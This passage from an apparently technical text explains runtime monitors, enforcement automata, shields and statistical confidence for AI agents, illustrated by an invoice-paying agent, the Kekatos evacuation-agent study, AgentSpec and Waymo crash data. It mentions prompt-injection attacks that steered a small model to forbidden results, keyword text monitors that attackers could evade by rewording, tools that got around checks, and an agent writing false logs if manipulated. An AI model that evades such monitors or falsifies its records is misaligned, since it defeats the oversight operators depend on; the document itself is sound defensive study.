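Whether R4 meets this condition depends on what happens after a false delivery. If the record always looks the same as it would after a real delivery, nobody can detect the false one by reading it. If a storekeeper who has no dealings with the supplier counts the toner at the end of each month and records the result, and every shortage shows up in the next count, the monitor can detect any payment for missing toner within about a month. If the company instead relies on somebody eventually complaining that the printers have run out, and somebody always does, the monitor will detect every false delivery, but with no limit on how long it takes.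 Bollig gives an abstract example of each of the three cases.

The monitor then relies on a small world model, which assumes that the storekeeper is honest and counts correctly. A proof of R4 would need a larger model, because it would have to cover everything that suppliers might do and not only what has already arrived. But a wrong count can still make the monitor's verdict wrong, and the verdict comes after the agent has paid.

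### Rules that compare several runs

Suppose the company will pay at most £400 for a box of toner and wants to keep that limit secret. The agent knows the limit because it negotiates with suppliers by email. The company adds a rule that no confidential data may influence what outsiders see.

A runtime monitor cannot tell from a single trace whether an agent's limit influenced its offer. Suppose a supplier asks for an offer and the agent replies with £380. If the agent would also have offered £380 with a limit of £500, perhaps the limit had no influence. If it would have offered £480, the limit did influence the offer, and a supplier who understands the pattern can work out the limit. The trace is the same in both cases because it contains only one limit and one offer.

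The rule concerns pairs of runs:

for all possible runs σ and τ, if σ and τ differ only in their confidential inputs, then outsiders see the same thing in both.

Researchers call a rule that relates several runs a hyperproperty. Alpern and Schneider's division into safety and liveness does not cover such rules, because nobody can judge a single run against them without looking at the others. Bollig's notes discuss a closely related property called opacity, which holds when an outsider can never know that a secret event has happened. Proving opacity means showing that every run containing the secret event looks to the outsider like some run without it, which requires a model of all possible runs.

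Some monitors read several traces together. If the company runs two copies of the agent on the same emails, with limits of £400 and £500, a difference between their offers could refute the rule. Matching offers would not prove the rule, since the copies might differ on the next email. If the agent uses a language model, two copies with the same limit may also make different offers by chance, so the company would have to run each version many times and compare how often each offer comes up.

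### Getting events from an AI agent

So far the monitor has received well-defined events such as pay(118). An agent built on a language model produces tool calls and a lot of text, and something has to turn these into events.

Tool calls are the easier part of the record to translate into events. If an agent can pay only through a tool that takes an invoice number and an amount, a few lines of code can turn each successful call into a payment event. That code should run between the agent and the tool, so that the event describes what the tool received. An agent that wrote its own log could write a false one if it were confused or manipulated.

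Rules that depend on text are harder to monitor. Suppose the company forbids the agent to pay an invoice after the supplier has withdrawn it. Suppliers withdraw invoices in sentences like "please ignore our last bill, we got the quantities wrong". The automaton for this rule is trivial, but it needs an event called withdraw(i), and a person or a program has to read the email to produce that event. In practice, the reader will often be another language model.

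Suppose the second model misses 2% of withdrawals and wrongly flags 1% of other emails as withdrawals. The company receives 5,000 emails about invoices in a year, and 50 of them are withdrawals. The model will miss about one withdrawal, and if the agent pays that invoice, the monitor will report nothing. The model will also wrongly flag about 50 other emails. If each concerns a valid invoice that the agent then pays, the monitor will report about 50 false violations.

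The automaton gives the correct verdict on the events it receives. But the guarantee that a verdict never changes is a problem when a later email shows that the second model misread an earlier one. The model's error rates may also change if a supplier learns which phrases it misses.

### The multi-aspect study

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, a 2026 study by Nikolaos Kekatos and six colleagues, tests a way to combine exact rules with judgements about text. The researchers translate everything an agent does into events that record the time, who acted, the kind of event, the tool, its inputs and any labels about the content. Three monitors read the same events. The first checks rules about location, such as where an aircraft may fly or which computers may hold a medical record. The second checks the order and timing of events, and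 the third checks the content of text.

The main example is an agent that plans military medical evacuations. An aircraft with a protective medical marking must not carry anything unrelated to its medical purpose. The agent requests the marking, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list and sends the aircraft across. Each call looks acceptable on its own, but the amended list mentions ammunition in its free text, while the official cargo field still reads "cargo". To detect the violation, a monitor has to track the aircraft's location, store the fact that it has the marking, and interpret the free text.

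One tool call may make several facts true at once. If the software feeds these facts to the monitor as separate steps, every time limit in the rules silently shifts, so the researchers give all the facts from one call the same timestamp.

The study uses four verdicts: satisfied, violated, presumably satisfied and presumably violated. "Presumably" means that the verdict rests on a guess about a text, not that it depends on future events, as "not yet known" would. The overall verdict is the worst of the three monitors' verdicts, with a record of which monitors were responsible. Every rule in the study concerns the past or the present, so no verdict has to wait for later events, but the framework cannot express a rule such as "the casualty must reach a surgical facility", or the original R3.

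Kekatos and colleagues first wrote nine attacks and nine harmless sequences for the evacuation agent and connected the monitors to software that could block a call.

| Monitors in use | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless sequences with a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Any one of the three | 78% | 0% |
| The best pair | 33% | 0% |
| All three, refusing only definite violations | 11% | 0% |
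| All three, also refusing presumed violations | 0% | 0% |
| A check on each call with no memory | 67% | 33% |

Zero out of nine is weak evidence because it is compatible with a true success rate of almost 30%. The researchers therefore generated 400 random variations of their scenarios. The three monitors missed no attacks and refused no harmless sequences, so the 95% upper limits on those two error rates are 1.8% and 2.0%, respectively. The variations also exposed a bug in the monitoring software, which had refused all 33 harmless sequences of one type because it looked up the same permission under two different names.

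MonPoly, an established monitoring program, gave the same results as the researchers' own timing monitor at every point in the evacuation scenarios. The other two monitors have not been compared this way. Checking an event took about five millionths of a second on average, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle.

Most of these tests used scripted actions. In one that used a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, an attacker's instruction led the model to a forbidden result in six of 12 runs without the monitors and in none of 12 with them. In a larger simulation, a simple planner that did not know the rules broke them in 77% of 400 missions without monitoring and in none with it. The planner delivered the casualty's record in every unmonitored mission but in only 85% of the monitored ones, because in the rest it could not reach any permitted facility.

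The study is good evidence that rules about a sequence of actions need a monitor with a memory, but much weaker evidence about how well software can judge text. The text monitor looks for words from a fixed list, and nobody has measured its error rate. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could defeat it by choosing other words. They also designed the attacks themselves, with their own rules in mind, and the 400 variations come from the same seven families of scenarios.

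The framework covers only observable changes and actions that pass through the monitored interface. When the researchers probed it, they found tools that got around a check. They also assume that the record correctly identifies who was responsible for each event that satisfies an obligation. For R1, the record must correctly show whether a manager or the agent itself approved the payment.

### What a silent monitor establishes

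If the monitor for R1 and R2 has raised no alarm by the end of March, the company knows that the agent has kept both rules so far in this run, provided that the monitor was working and received every relevant event. A monitor that lost its connection on 3 March would also have raised no alarm after that date, so the company should have the monitor report regularly that it is still receiving events.

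Any violation of a safety property shows at a definite event, so while the monitor is silent, the agent has kept the rule so far. If the monitor stays silent for ever, the agent keeps the rule for ever. Bauer and colleagues show that permanent silence doesn't guarantee this for every monitorable rule. For example, an agent that never pays anybody breaks the combination of R2 and R3 without ever causing an alarm.

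The company also can't infer from the silence in March how the agent behaves in other runs. Perhaps no supplier sent a duplicate invoice that month, in which case the R2 monitor would have been silent even if the agent pays every invoice without checking for duplicates. A proof of R2 would have covered the duplicate that arrives in April. The monitor can only report the second payment when the agent makes it, unless the company also lets it block payments. Whether many months without an alert would justify more confidence is a statistical question, and the answer depends on how closely April resembles those months.

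## Monitors that block actions, and proofs about the monitor

An enforcement monitor is a runtime monitor that can block or change an action before it takes effect. If the company lets its monitor block payments, the monitor can stop the agent from paying invoice 118 a second time. The payment code that the company could prove correct is also an enforcement monitor, because it refuses any request that would break R1 (no payment over £500 without recorded approval) or R2 (never pay the same invoice twice).

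### A guarantee with no premise about the agent

The earlier proof that the payment tool never pays an invoice twice also applies to other safety properties. Suppose a monitor keeps a list of the actions it has allowed, and allows a new action only if the list with that action added still satisfies the property. If the empty list satisfies the property, as it does for R1 and R2, every later list will too.

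This argument says nothing about how the agent chooses its actions, so it holds for an agent that nobody understands. It does depend on five conditions:

1. Every action that could break the rule passes through the monitor.
2. The agent cannot alter the monitor, its rules or its records.
3. The monitor decides before the action takes effect.
4. Whenever the monitor blocks an action, a safe alternative exists.
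5. The monitor's code does what the argument assumes, which somebody has to prove.

The company can meet all five for R1 and R2. It gives the bank password only to the payment code, and runs that code where the agent can't write to it. A bank transfer can wait a few milliseconds for a decision. Not paying is always a safe alternative, since it breaks neither rule. The proof concerns only a short, ordinary program.

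### What stopping a run can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it only watches a program's steps and halts the program when the next one would break the rule. Write P(σ) if the run σ is acceptable. The rule has to meet three requirements:

- It judges each run on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once a run τ is unacceptable, no continuation repairs it: ¬P(τ) ⇒ ¬P(τσ) for every σ.
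- Every unacceptable run becomes so after finitely many steps: ¬P(σ) ⇒ ¬P(σ[..i]) for some i, where σ[..i] is the first i steps.

The second requirement follows because the monitor can't predict what the program will do next. A run that is unacceptable now might become acceptable later, but the program might also stop here, so the monitor can't allow it.

Together, the requirements mean that the rule must be a safety property, as R1 and R2 are. Such monitors also combine easily. Running one for R1 alongside one for R2 enforces both rules, and the company can prove each monitor correct separately.

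However, a monitor that can only halt the agent can't enforce some safety properties. With a thirty-day deadline, R3 (pay every valid invoice) is a safety property, but halting the agent on day 29 doesn't keep the deadline from passing. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. If the rule counted the program's steps instead of seconds, a monitor could enforce it, because a halted program takes no more steps.

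### Dropping and adding actions

If the agent tries to pay a bill twice, the company would probably rather refuse that one payment than halt the agent. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) compared four kinds of monitor by what they can do to a program's stream of actions.

| Monitor | Powers | Possible use on the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation automaton | Halt the program | Shut the agent down when it tries to pay invoice 118 again |
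| Suppression automaton | Halt, or drop single actions | Drop the second payment and let the agent carry on |
| Insertion automaton | Halt, or add actions | Send the approval request that the agent forgot |
| Edit automaton | Halt, drop and add | Pay an invoice that is nearly overdue, then drop the agent's late payment |

A monitor is judged by two standards, soundness and transparency. It is sound if everything it outputs obeys the rule. It is transparent if it preserves the meaning of the agent's actions whenever the agent was already obeying the rule. A monitor that blocks every payment is sound for R1 and R2 but not transparent.

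How much the extra powers help depends on how strictly one reads transparency. On the strict reading, the monitor must pass on each action of an acceptable run before it looks at the next. If the program might do anything in any order, all four kinds of monitor can then enforce only safety properties. On the looser reading, the output only has to be equivalent to the input, and an edit automaton can enforce any rule about single finite runs. It holds back actions until the run so far obeys the rule, then releases them together. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, customers in a market take apples and pay for them. The monitor holds back the take action until the customer pays, so nobody outside sees apples leave without payment.

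The same technique helps with R4 (pay only what the company truly owes). A monitor that relies on the storekeeper's monthly count can report a payment for missing toner only after the company has paid. An edit automaton could hold each payment until the count confirms the delivery. The company would still depend on the storekeeper to be honest and accurate, and suppliers would wait longer for their money. A month-end count might come too late for the thirty-day deadline, so somebody would have to count more often.

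Edit automata also help meet that deadline. The monitor could pay a valid invoice on day 29 and then drop the agent's own payment if it came later, so R2 still holds. This works for a £90 invoice, but a £640 invoice still needs a manager's approval, which the monitor can't give. An action added to satisfy R3 could break R1, so monitors that add actions don't combine as safely as monitors that only halt.

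If an agent needs an answer from the bank before it can choose its next step, it will be stuck while the monitor holds its action back. The theorem about edit automata doesn't show that the original R3 can be enforced, because it assumes that the monitor can hold back any event in a run, and the monitor can't stop invoices from arriving.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

A monitor can't save a car heading for a cliff just by blocking its next action. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, handles such cases with three parts: a capable controller that nobody has proved safe, a simpler fallback controller that has been proved safe, and a rule for switching between them. The village water tank with its backup controller was an example.

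The switching rule needs to act while the fallback can still succeed. Suppose the rule gets to decide every T seconds, the car is moving at v metres per second, it can accelerate by at most a, and the fallback can brake by at least b. The capable controller may keep control for another period only if the distance to the edge is at least

vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / 2b.

The first two terms are the furthest the car could travel before the next decision, and the last is its stopping distance from the highest speed it could have reached by then. At 20 metres per second, with a = 3, b = 6 and a decision every tenth of a second, the total is about 36 metres. With only one decision per second, the total rises to about 66 metres. A slower monitor has to intervene earlier, so more of the capable controller's potential performance is lost.

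The proof covers the fallback and the switching rule, and allows the capable controller to do anything the car physically can. Its main assumption is about the brakes. On an icy road where b is only 2, the car needs about 105 metres, so a rule that waits until 36 metres will let it go over the edge. This doesn't contradict the proof, which applies only when the braking assumption holds.

### Shields

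Simplex needs somebody to design the fallback. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, a program can compute the safe choices instead. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, call the result a shield. They start from a safety property and a simplified model of the surroundings, and treat the problem as a game:

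1. In each turn the environment makes a move, and then the system chooses an action.
2. The program marks as lost every state that already breaks the rule.
3. It also marks any state where the environment has a move after which every action leads to a lost state, and repeats this until it finds no more.
4. The shield allows only actions that lead to states still unmarked.

Suppose a car is on a road divided into squares, and each turn it can change its speed by one square per turn. A car two squares from the edge at speed three hasn't broken any rule. But even if it brakes as hard as it can, it moves two squares, then one more, and falls. The program marks this state as lost, so the shield never lets the car reach it.

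A shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterwards, by checking the choice and replacing it if it is unsafe. In an example from *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the rule is that the agent must never collide with anything, and the shield replaces a dangerous choice with a right turn. The rule holds even while the agent is still learning and choosing badly.

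Alshiekh and colleagues design their shields for minimum interference, meaning that a shield forbids an action only if, according to the simplified model, it could endanger safety. The guarantee fails unless the model allows for everything the real surroundings might do. If the model also allows for things that never happen, the shield blocks actions that are actually safe. The model can leave out whatever doesn't matter to the safety rule, so a shield can be far simpler to compute than a full controller.

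### Rules for language-model agents

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, built a small language for writing such rules for agents based on language models. Each rule names an event that triggers it, conditions to check, and what to do if they all hold. R1 might look like this:

```
rule @large_payment
trigger pay
check
  over_500
  !has_approval
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

Before the agent pays, the software runs two small functions, `over_500` and `has_approval`. If the amount is over £500 and there is no approval, the software pauses and asks a person. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a fixed action, or tell the language model about the problem and let it choose again. Letting the model choose again adds no guarantee unless the monitor checks the new choice too.

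The researchers tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. They wrote the first set of rules by hand, then had OpenAI's o1 model write a second set.

| Agent and test | Hand-written rules | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Code-writing agent, 750 risky instructions | Caught over 90% of unsafe runs | Caught 87.26% of risky code |
| Household robot, ten kinds of hazard | Hazardous tasks completed fell to 0%, from as much as 78.57% in one category | 95.56% of alarms were correct, and the rules caught 70.96% of hazards |
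| Self-driving software, eight scenarios in which it broke traffic rules | Complied in every scenario | Prevented violations in five of the eight |

Checking the rules took only milliseconds, but AgentSpec reduced the share of safe tasks the robot completed from 58.62% to 54.26%.

The detailed results for code show another cost. The agent tried to run a program in 422 of the 750 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of those. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and passed 58 as harmless. About one alarm in six therefore took up a person's time for nothing, even though every instruction in the test was meant to be risky. (The figure of over 90% leaves out two categories where the agent's programs turned out not to contain the risk.)

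The researchers wrote the robot's rules from descriptions of the same dangers that they tested, so the zeros for the robot show that the language can express such rules, but not that people will think of the right ones. The o1 results are a better guide to whether rules will cover new dangers, because the researchers tested o1's rules for code and robots on cases the model hadn't seen. In those tests, its rules for the robot missed almost three hazards in ten.

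Wang and colleagues also didn't prove their monitor correct. It relies on functions such as one that decides whether a robot may pour water on an object, using a list of things that can safely get wet. An error in such a function would make a rule fail even if the rest of the rule were correct.

AgentSpec intercepts actions inside the software framework that runs the agent. NVIDIA's OpenShell, a 2026 system for running agents in sandboxes (restricted environments), instead uses a separate supervisor outside the agent's workload to check each outgoing request. The supervisor can let an agent read from a service but not write to it. It also holds the real passwords and adds them to a request only after approving it. The invoice agent wouldn't have the bank password, so it could pay only through the supervisor, which would help with the first two conditions.

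### Checking what a proof assumed

Monitors can also watch the surroundings instead of the agent, to check the assumptions A that the proof of a rule φ depends on. For example, the faster cruise-control proof assumed that a driver never presses both pedals at once, which might be false.

Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, write such assumptions once, in a notation for the orders in which events may occur. From this text, their software produces both the environment that the model checker uses before the system runs and a monitor that compares real events with the assumptions once the system is running. This prevents the monitor from checking something slightly different from what the proof assumed. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, added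 a language that makes the assumptions easier to write and applied the method to a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity.

If φ is a safety property and the monitor has found no violation of A, the proof still applies to everything the system has done so far. If the monitor finds a violation during testing, the developers can correct the assumption and redo the proof. If it finds one after deployment, Ferrando and colleagues recommend handing control to a person or a failsafe system.

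An alarm doesn't mean that the system has done anything wrong. *Increasing Confidence in Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) makes the same point about regulators' approvals, which also rest on assumptions. When an assumption fails, the system may still be safe, but it is operating outside the conditions under which the regulator approved it.

The alarm may come too late, though. Detecting that a driver has pressed both pedals doesn't help much if the car crashes as soon as that happens. Fisher and colleagues suggest predicting such failures instead. For example, a drone's monitor can estimate whether the battery will last for the rest of the mission and the flight home, rather than wait for it to run low. The prediction needs a model of the battery, which could also be wrong.

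One version of the proof of R2 for the invoice agent assumed that the bank refuses repeat payments. A monitor could check the bank statement for two transfers with the same invoice number and suspend all payments if it found any. The company would lose one double payment, but it would learn that the assumption was false much sooner than it would from the annual accounts.

### Proving what a permission allows

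The proof of R1 assumed that only managers can record approvals. A careless change to the agent's permissions could make that assumption false without anybody touching the payment code, so it makes sense to check permission changes before they take effect.

NVIDIA includes a policy prover in OpenShell that uses formal logic to check whether the permissions in a policy stay within boundaries set by the operator. According to the guide *Policy Prover*, it translates the policy into constraints for Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. In simplified form, Z3 looks for a request r such that

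allowed(r) ∧ forbidden(r).

Suppose the company stores approvals in the folder payments/approvals, and a developer lets the agent write anywhere in payments so that it can save notes. Z3 would quickly find an r that satisfies both conditions, such as writing the file payments/approvals/118. The developer could then narrow the permission to payments/notes. If Z3 then proves that no r satisfies both conditions, the proof covers every possible file name, which is more than any tester could try.

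Permissions suit formal proof because they are short, exact and written by people. The proof only has to establish what the policy allows the agent to do, so nobody has to predict what the agent will do. But the proof covers only the permissions as the prover models them. If the model left out a second folder where the payment code also looks for approvals, the proof would be correct and R1 could still fail.

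Some policies contain parts that a solver can't interpret. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) describes a similar prover for conditions written in CEL, a language for expressing policies. If a possible violation depends on a custom function the prover can't translate, it returns "Inconclusive" instead of reporting a violation. Google says that every violation the tool reports is therefore real. But an inconclusive result doesn't prove that a policy is safe, and a cautious company would withhold the permission until someone had reviewed the result.

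### Rules that block too much or too little

The usual complaint about enforcement monitors is that they obstruct legitimate work. Schneider points out that enforcing a stricter rule always enforces the looser one too, and that the strictest rule forbids everything. The company could enforce R1 by requiring approval for every payment. With 5,000 payments a year, managers would get about 20 requests every working day, and they might soon approve them without reading them.

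Better rules can reduce the number of harmless actions that a monitor refuses. For the medical evacuation agent, monitors with a memory stopped more attacks than a check without one, and also refused fewer harmless sequences of actions. But a precise rule takes more work to write, and it needs information that the monitor may not have.

A monitor can't enforce some rules exactly. The company wants its secret price limit not to influence what suppliers see, but that rule concerns several possible runs, so it fails Schneider's first requirement. A monitor can enforce a cruder rule that implies it, such as Schneider's example of forbidding a program to send any message after it has read a file. Under that rule, an agent that had read the limit couldn't leak it, but it couldn't negotiate with suppliers either.

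The opposite complaint is that steps permitted by every rule can still cause harm. The £300 payment for toner that never arrived breaks neither R1 nor R2, so even a monitor proved correct would allow it. The company could add rules that hold payments until the stock count or cap the agent's monthly spending. A cap would limit the loss from mistakes that nobody foresaw. But the company can't write a rule against harm in general, because a monitor needs something definite to check.

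This objection is serious for anyone who assumes that an agent is safe because its monitor has been proved correct. The proof covers only the rules that people wrote. A few rules about money may prevent most of the serious damage a bookkeeping agent could do, but an agent that gives medical advice may cause harm through what its answers say, and it is much harder to specify exactly which answers a monitor should block.

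### When stopping is not safe

Halting works well for payments because an unpaid invoice can usually wait. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and stopping a car can be dangerous too. One of the traffic violations in the AgentSpec tests was a car stopping in the fast lane behind an obstacle.

Simplex and shields address this by giving the system a safe action other than stopping, and by keeping it in states where such an action is still available. An aircraft might never fly out of reach of a place to land. This restricts what the system can do long before anything goes wrong. For example, a car that allows for a child stepping out from behind any parked van has to drive slowly past every parked van.

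Sometimes no safe state exists. For example, R1 and the thirty-day deadline conflict if a manager never answers a request to approve a £640 invoice. In the shield's game, the manager's silence lets the environment win, so the program would mark every state with such an invoice as lost. No monitor can guarantee both rules unless the company changes the deadline or assumes that its managers will answer these requests.

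## How much confidence a clean operating record gives

A year without an alarm gives a company some reason to expect another good year, and statistics can put a number on how much. Suppose the invoice agent makes 5,000 payments in a year, with no enforcement monitor, and never breaks R2 (never pay the same invoice twice). Assume that each payment has the same probability p of being a double payment, and that the payments are independent of each other. The probability of a clean year is then

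(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁰.

If p were 1 in 1,000, fewer than 1% of years would be clean, so the company can reasonably rule that out. If p were 1 in 10,000, about 61% of years would be clean, so the record is hardly evidence against it.

By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. After n clean trials, the largest p they can't rule out satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

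p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996), rounded. With 5,000 payments a year, the limit is 0.06%, so a clean year can't rule out an agent that averages three double payments a year.

Statisticians call this a 95% upper confidence limit. A system worse than the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of so clean a record. This doesn't mean that the system has a 95% chance of being better than the limit, because that chance also depends on how likely the system was to be good before its record was known.

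The formula also shows how long a clean record has to be to support a given target:

| Target | Clean record needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| One double payment in 1,000 | 3,000 payments | About seven months, at 5,000 payments a year |
| One failed task in ten million | 30 million tasks | About 3,000 days, at 10,000 tasks a day |
| One failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | About 342,000 years, for one system |

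These are minimum figures. A single failure raises the limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the record has to be more than 50% longer to support the same claim.

### Failures too rare to test for

The billion-hour target is close to the usual requirement for civil airliners, which is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) thought this requirement reasonable in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft contains many critical systems.

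In the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli looked for ways to shorten the test. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* first considers running many copies at once. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running 10,000 copies continuously would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

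They also considered fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, 23 fixes would make the program reliable enough, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority's output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. One explanation is that some inputs are harder, so an input that makes one team's program fail is more likely to make another's fail. Measuring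 how often versions fail together would take as long as the original test, because those failures have to be so rare.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different calculation. They started with no opinion about the failure rate and worked out the chance that a system with t clean hours behind it will run for another s hours without failing:

t / (t + s).

By the arithmetic in "Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems", a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one. The paper also doubted that proof could fill the gap, and said that the set of problems for which proofs gave "practically complete" assurance was empty. That claim has held up less well than the arithmetic, since people have now proved a whole operating-system kernel correct, though only relative to a model of the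 hardware.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), the same two researchers said their basic message still held. They also clarified that the numerical limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible, because some readers thought they had proposed a fixed one, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. Faster computers had made huge simulated tests practical, but the main doubts were then whether the simulator was realistic and whether the program that checked the results was correct. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for a reactor 20 years earlier.

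The arithmetic still holds. The conclusion applies to tests that treat the software as a black box, and the software may still be extremely reliable. To show that it is, engineers need other evidence. Otherwise, they need a design in which no single program has to be that reliable. British nuclear guidelines required the second approach. Engineers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add separate safety mechanisms.

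### The record of driverless cars

Cars kill people much more often than airliners suffer catastrophic failures, so a road record can establish more. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how much. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million

miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and, at the human rate, 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Injuries are far more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to compare injury rates.

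Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not test-drive their cars far enough before release to demonstrate safety with regard to deaths. Waymo, an American company that runs driverless taxis, has since driven almost exactly the distance they calculated. Its latest analysis covers more than 270 million miles without a human driver in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, up to the end of June 2026. Most of this evidence arrived after the cars were in public service, so it is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's conclusion.

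The most detailed recent figures cover 220 million miles, up to the end of March 2026. Waymo (2026) compared its cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas over the same period, regardless of who was at fault. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) gives the differences in the number of crashes. The totals below are calculated from the percentages and these differences.

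| Crashes over 220 million miles | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 48 | 3 | 94% | 82% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed | 373 | 67 | 82% | 77% to 86% |
| Any reported injury | 862 | 155 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals are calculated as if the human figures were exact and the crashes independent, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger. Waymo had about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.9 for human drivers. By June, after 270 million miles, the reductions were 95% for serious or fatal injuries and 82% for all injuries.

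This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer injury crashes than human drivers in those cities. The human benchmark could be wrong, since many people never report minor crashes and taxis don't use the same streets as everyone else. But the benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to account for the result.

Insurance claims give similar results. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers in general, and 90% lower than for drivers of new cars with modern driver assistance. The second comparison makes it unlikely that Waymo's advantage is only due to other people driving older cars.

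The newest peer-reviewed comparison, published in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo reports that the study found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) measured what share of driverless crashes belonged to each type, across every company that reports them to the American regulator. It also found relatively few crashes at intersections, but because it didn't use mileage, it can't show whether any other company's cars crash less often than people do.

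The record is not enough to show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over 270 million miles. Even if Waymo had none, cars no safer than human drivers would match that record by chance about 5% of the time. With one death, the distance needed for the same confidence would rise to about 435 million miles. At its current rate of more than four million miles a week, Waymo would take about 42 years to reach the 8.8 billion miles needed for a precise estimate of the death rate.

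The record also can't establish how the cars would do on icy roads, since none of the five cities has snowy winters. It is reasonable to expect cars with far fewer serious injuries to have fewer deaths too, but that expectation depends on how serious-injury crashes and fatal crashes are related, rather than on the death count alone.

### Adding a proof to the record

The 3/n limit is calculated only from a system's operating record, which seems wasteful if engineers have already proved part of the system correct. Bayesian inference can combine the proof with the record. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates those probabilities as results arrive. But nobody can justify a probability for every possible rate, and when the record contains few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior.

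In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use conservative Bayesian inference, which lets an assessor state only a belief they can defend instead of a full prior distribution. The belief might be "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most one in a million". They then consider every prior consistent with that belief and report the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

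Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and wants to claim that it is at most some larger rate p. The worst prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above p. A much worse system would probably have failed already, so the hardest case to rule out is a system that only just misses the target. After n trials without a failure, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

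θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Take a proof of R2 that assumes the bank refuses repeat payments. If that assumption and the rest of the trusted base are sound, the company thinks at most one payment in a million will be a double payment, perhaps because of a hardware fault. It wants to be 95% confident that the rate is at most one in 10,000. The clean record it needs depends on how much it trusted the proof and its assumptions beforehand:

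| Prior confidence in the proof and its assumptions | Clean payments needed | Time at 5,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52,000 | Over ten years |
| 50% | 30,000 | Six years |
| 90% | 7,500 | 18 months |
| 95% | None | None |

The 3/n limit would require about 30,000 payments whatever the company believed. With this method, the company can therefore avoid years of observation if it trusts the proof, but it needs more evidence than the 3/n limit requires if it doubts the proof.

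Zhao and colleagues apply the same reasoning to cars. Nobody can prove a car's neural networks correct, but many cars have a simple safety system, such as one that can stop the car. If verifying that system makes people 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, are enough to show that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. If they are only 10% confident, they need 476 million.

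The weak point is where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems with similar proofs turned out to be free of safety faults. That is the right question, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting the answers. Their earlier paper gives a rough idea of how much history the company would need. If a method has worked in all of m previous projects, and people knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it works next time is

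(m + 1) / (m + 2).

Eight successful proofs out of eight would justify 90% confidence that the next one will succeed, but 99% confidence would require 98 out of 98. These figures also hold only if the projects are alike, and it is hard to say how similar a payment system is to an operating-system kernel.

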